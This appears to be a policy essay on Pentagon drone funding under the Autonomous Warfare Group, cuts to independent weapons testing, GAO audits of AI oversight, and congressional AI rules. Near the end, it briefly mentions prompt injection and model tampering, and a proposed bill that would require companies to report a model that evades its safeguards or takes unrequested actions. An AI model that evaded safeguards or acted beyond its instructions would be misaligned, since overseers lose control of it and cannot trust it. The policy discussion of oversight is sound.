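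The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, but only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depends on *reconciliation*, a separate kind of bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The $1 billion alone would still be more than four times the 2026 amount.

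Officials chose this route partly because it gives them longer to spend the money. According to Defense One, they have up to five years, and the group probably does not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend such a sum in one year. Spread evenly, the money would come to about $11 billion a year.

All of the request is research and development money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the group will buy "incremental capability" and keep changing it, rather than fix a design and order it in bulk as in a normal purchase. But DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* quotes the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, as saying that the wider drone request of more than $70 billion would all go into "existing systems and technologies". So the "research" label covers a good deal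 of equipment that units may soon use. Because the group's money is in code 6.4, a unit could receive drones in some numbers while the drones still count as prototypes and have not had formal operational tests.

When officials presented the request, they did not say what share would go to safety, security or independent testing. Hurst said that the group was working with companies to test different systems and was giving them "live feedback". A group whose job is to get drones into service quickly is not an independent judge of them, though its feedback could be very useful. One per cent of the full request would be $546 million, about 31 times what DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme received in 2019. If only the regular $1 billion arrives, 1 per cent would be $10 million, which might pay for one or two thorough red-team exercises.

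Members of Congress have worried that Directive 3000.09 was not written for autonomous weapons on this scale. Defense One overstates the problem by calling human oversight of thousands of systems at once "a mathematical impossibility". If 1,000 drones each ask permission to attack once every ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to decide, 50 people can keep up. It would be hard to find 50 well-trained people with working radio links, and they might start to approve requests without thinking. But the directive does not require a person to approve each target, so the more pressing question is whether anybody has tested how the swarm behaves without human intervention.

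Congress seems unlikely to provide the full amount. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were already doubtful about another reconciliation bill in June. By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill meant to contain the money was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought any smaller bill would have to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

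The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion from the one-time request into regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The committee released the bill seven weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. Of the $69 billion, $9.4 billion goes to Golden Dome, a missile defence project, and some of the rest pays for munitions, so the Autonomous Warfare Group will probably get much less than it wanted. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash" cannot achieve it alone. Steady funding would also suit safety research, because a red team or a set of test cases becomes more valuable with each new version of a drone.

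Smith reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026) that the Pentagon would also consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones.

### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the independent testing office, DOT&E, in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves. DOT&E approves and monitors those tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

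On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to reorganise at once. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The order also ended the support of contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's raw test data. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit dated 30 June, gives the number of posts by area:

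| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These areas account for only 89 of the original 126 posts, so the breakdown probably omits some parts of the old office. By January 2026 the department had restored some posts. Cyber assessment had regained nearly all of its posts, which may help if the office adopts methods from SABER. Land warfare, the most obvious area for testing ground robots, still had only about a quarter of its earlier posts.

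The office also reduced the number of weapons programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had about two programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and nearly four in January 2026. This ratio is a crude measure of the extra workload because it includes administrative staff and leaves out military officers.

Hegseth justified the cuts on grounds of cost and speed. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the cuts were supposed to save $300 million a year. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. His argument has some merit. Auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and a second layer of testers may well repeat work the services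 have already done. Some programmes removed from the oversight list had been cancelled or merged, so dropping them saved effort without any loss.

However, the $300 million saving is only about half of 1 per cent of the request for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The argument about redundancy also depends on the services having enough testers of their own, but members of Congress say the services have been cutting theirs too.

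According to GAO, the reorganisation reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which is a serious problem for overseeing tests of drones that rely on radio links and GPS. The break in the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a shortage of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Staff thought that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

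This is decent evidence that the office is weaker, but it does not show that any weapon has reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. Much of it comes from interviews with employees who had lost colleagues and had a reason to want them back. The audit also ended 13 months after the order, which was too early for many faults to have been discovered.

The effects may be greater for autonomous systems than for most weapons, because many of them are likely to take the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment that skips many of the usual steps. The testing office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of such programmes, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 of these programmes. The auditors reported that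 some staff worried the services could use the fast route to avoid certain operational tests, but they did not report finding any case of this.

The cuts also weaken one of the usual excuses for leaving safety out of research, that professional testers will find a drone's faults later. The testing office now has far fewer people and might never put the drone on its oversight list.

Faster fielding does not have to mean less testing. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's testing policies, which were meant to help weapons arrive sooner. They included bringing in testers when a programme plans its purchases, testing in repeated cycles, and using detailed computer models of the equipment. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not carried out any of them, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator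 Warren's office (2026) published.

The same letter cites section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which Congress passed in response to the cuts. The section requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who signed the letter, argued that the audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

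### The end of the public test reports

By 31 July 2026, the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the demands for an explanation that followed. Warren and Norcross wrote that they saw no justification for withholding reports that had never been secret, and urged the department to put them back.

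The law is less clear than the lawmakers suggest about whether the office must post its reports online. When a report is classified or restricted, the director must also give Congress a version that needs no such controls. The sentence the lawmakers quote does not mention a website, so the office might comply by sending the reports to Congress without posting them. The lawmakers' better argument is that for more than 40 years Congress has wanted the public to see these findings.

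The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has archived the old reports and oversight lists on its website. Losing new reports would matter more. A university group or small company starting work on a drone could use such reports to learn how earlier systems had failed in realistic trials, and outsiders could use them to check whether autonomous weapons were improving. Without them, outsiders would know even less about what happens after a research programme hands over its product.

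### The audit of ten AI uses

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, was also short of staff to promote Responsible AI. In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO described the job of CDAO's Responsible AI Division as speeding up adoption by building trust through testing, assessment and monitoring. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

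Components of the department had reported 378 uses of AI by that month, and officials believed the true number was higher. With three people, the division would have 126 reported uses per person, not counting requests for help with research projects.

Bot Mutiny reports that a council that coordinates this work across the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others had done while it was building its own oversight system. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting how often it must meet, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again". The lapse and many of the staffing problems began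 before the January 2026 strategy, so the push for speed can't be their original cause.

The auditors also surveyed ten components of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Do any of the system's requirements match the department's Responsible AI priorities? | Four said none did |
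| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine said yes |
| Has the component taken steps in guidance to set up oversight activities? | Seven said yes |

The components had made more progress on committees than on the systems. An oversight body can do little about a drone that confuses buses with tanks if nobody has listed that mistake as a risk or plans to look for it in service.

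A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

These answers do not show how common the problems are. The auditors did not choose the ten uses at random from the 378, and GAO cautions against applying the results to the whole department. Even in a random sample of ten, finding four without matching requirements would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Each component supplied one case, so the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, counts as much as the entire Army.

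The ten cases are an even poorer guide to research. The survey covered particular uses of AI, whereas the 2020 review by Konaev and colleagues covered research budgets. DARPA, which ran most of the safety programmes in that review, was not among the ten components. A laboratory may have many early projects that never appear on a list of uses. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the new strategy, so its answers can't be used to measure the strategy's effect on safety work. They are more useful as examples, and the four offices with no matching requirements are enough to show that the department's priorities are not automatically applied to individual systems.

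The auditors recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's shortage of staff. The department agreed by email to both recommendations, but neither had a completion date.

### Safety research moves to the companies

DARPA paid researchers to find out whether a taxiing aircraft was safe, and the money appeared in its budget. With a commercial language model, the company that makes it pays for the training, looks for dangerous behaviour, tries to correct it and sells the same model to banks, hospitals and the Pentagon. The Pentagon pays for access, perhaps with some changes for military networks. A review of defence research budgets would therefore miss most of the safety work on such a model, and would not reveal if the company had done very little.

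The department now depends heavily on these companies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the department signed contracts with four leading AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". It left out Anthropic after a dispute over the company's restrictions on surveillance and warfare. Hegseth's strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

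Relying on companies has advantages. Industry reportedly invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to a separate GAO audit of AI purchases. That is about 13 times the Pentagon's entire science and technology programme in fiscal 2025. Most of it presumably went on computers and more capable models, but even 1 per cent spent on safety would be $2.5 billion. Another advantage is that when a company fixes a fault, all its customers benefit.

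But a company will concentrate on the faults that most of its customers care about. It has less reason to test how a model handles a brigade's fuel orders while the enemy jams half the messages and forges the rest. Somebody who knows how brigades work has to write those tests, and the government will probably have to pay for them.

Testers also need to know what data a model was trained on. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's paper mainly about how the services could share models, cites a department manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model might do well because it has memorised the answers. The rule is especially hard to apply to commercial models, because if the supplier won't disclose its training data, testers can't check whether it includes their questions. They can write new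 questions and keep them secret, but they will have to write more if the supplier sees the test.

Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, but Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, a model that takes six months to authorise will be two releases behind when the services approve it.

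Testing language models should take less time than that. By the 3/*p* rule, showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent questions without a mistake. A computer can put these to a model in a few hours. If people then need five minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 250 hours, or about three working days for ten people. Testing the drone requires real flights in real weather and can't be done that quickly, so a 30-day target is much more reasonable for software that drafts supply orders than for software that identifies tanks.

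Repeated testing wastes some of the time. Courtney points out that each service sets its own standard of evidence and gives no formal weight to another's approval. The Navy could test a model from scratch even though the Air Force had already tested it for a similar job. Courtney proposes a shared certification system with levels based on risk, and a standard list of the data and components that went into each model. Better records of past contracts would also help. GAO found that the department was not prepared to share lessons from its AI purchases, such as useful terms on testing, because its policies did not require anyone to collect them.

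Hegseth also wants AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". A supplier may ban a military task because of its values, or because it doubts that the model can do the task reliably. Removing these bans leaves the department to judge reliability itself. Military lawyers can establish that a use is lawful without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

### What Congress has required and proposed

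Congress has tried to put some of the missing checks into law. The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, contains several sections on AI, which Courtney summarises:

| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI within 180 days |
| 1513 | A framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, built on the department's existing ones |
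| 1515 | Yearly cyber security training that includes AI |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use |
| 1534 | Protected environments in which people can experiment with AI |
| 1535 | A steering committee on the future of AI |

The policy under section 1512 must cover some attacks that GARD and TrojAI also dealt with, such as tampering with a model or copying it by asking it many questions. It must also cover *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The policy and the assessment team were both due in June 2026, but the department has been slow to issue binding rules on AI before.

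The act has one important advantage over the department's own rules: the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute. But its sections mostly concern the security and assessment of models, and as Courtney describes them, none requires a research programme to include a safety task. The assessment team could fill part of that gap by publishing tests that laboratories could run on prototypes, but it could also spend all its time on commercial models, which have far more users.

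In October 2026 two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a bill aimed at the largest suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. They would have to tell the department how they protect their models, who has access to them, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or taken actions that nobody asked for. The main deadlines would be:

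- 72 hours after discovery for a national security incident, such as the theft of a model
- seven days for a weakness or worrying behaviour, counted from when the company finds that it is material
- every 90 days for a statement that earlier information is still accurate

The bill would give the department information that it now has to request contract by contract. This would be especially useful for faults that a company finds when the military is already using a model. But the bill would not require companies to fix the faults they report, and its security guidance for them would be voluntary. A small firm that built the drone's recognition model under a $5 million contract would not have to report anything. The bill has been introduced but does not appear to have come to a vote.

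The fiscal 2027 defence act, which includes proposed changes to the rules on autonomous weapons, was also unfinished in early December 2026. On 3 December Congress was still considering whether to add stricter controls on AI chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Until Congress agrees on a text and the president signs it, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 remains in force.
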